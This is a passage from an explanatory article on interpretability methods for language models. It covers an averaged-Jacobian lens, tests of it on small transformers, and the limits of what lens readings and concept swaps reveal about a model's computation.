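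By this account, the lens favours information such as a document's topic, which affects many tokens in much the same way. It gives less weight to whether a subject is singular or plural, which matters mainly at the verb and promotes a different word depending on the verb. Ostrow and colleagues propose a variant that gives more weight to effects that change quickly from token to token, and suggest it could pick out syntax. They have tried it only on an artificial task so far.

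They tested the theory in small transformers trained to track several hidden variables. When they varied magnitude or lag coherence, the averaged Jacobian ranked the variables in the predicted order in nearly every run. The ranking was less clean when they varied context coherence. In four open language models, the averaged Jacobian's leading directions were stronger and more coherent than random ones. The other baselines were principal component analysis and two time-series methods, so this study doesn't compare the lens with SAEs either.

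### Finding a variable without its computation

When the lens shows "spider" and the swap changes 8 to 6, we know that the model represents the animal and that later layers use it, but not how the model got from "spins webs" to "spider". It might have stored the whole phrase as a clue, or it might have combined separate features for animals and for webs. These would be different circuits, but both could give the same lens reading and the same result after the swap. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they have not identified what causes a concept to enter the representations that the lens reads.

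A lens reading also doesn't show that the task depends on the concept. In one experiment, the model read a Spanish passage, and the word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often whichever of four tasks followed. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the answer when the researchers asked which language the passage was in, or for a famous author who wrote in that language. But when they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model must have taken the language from somewhere else, and a circuit for the continuation would have to include that source.
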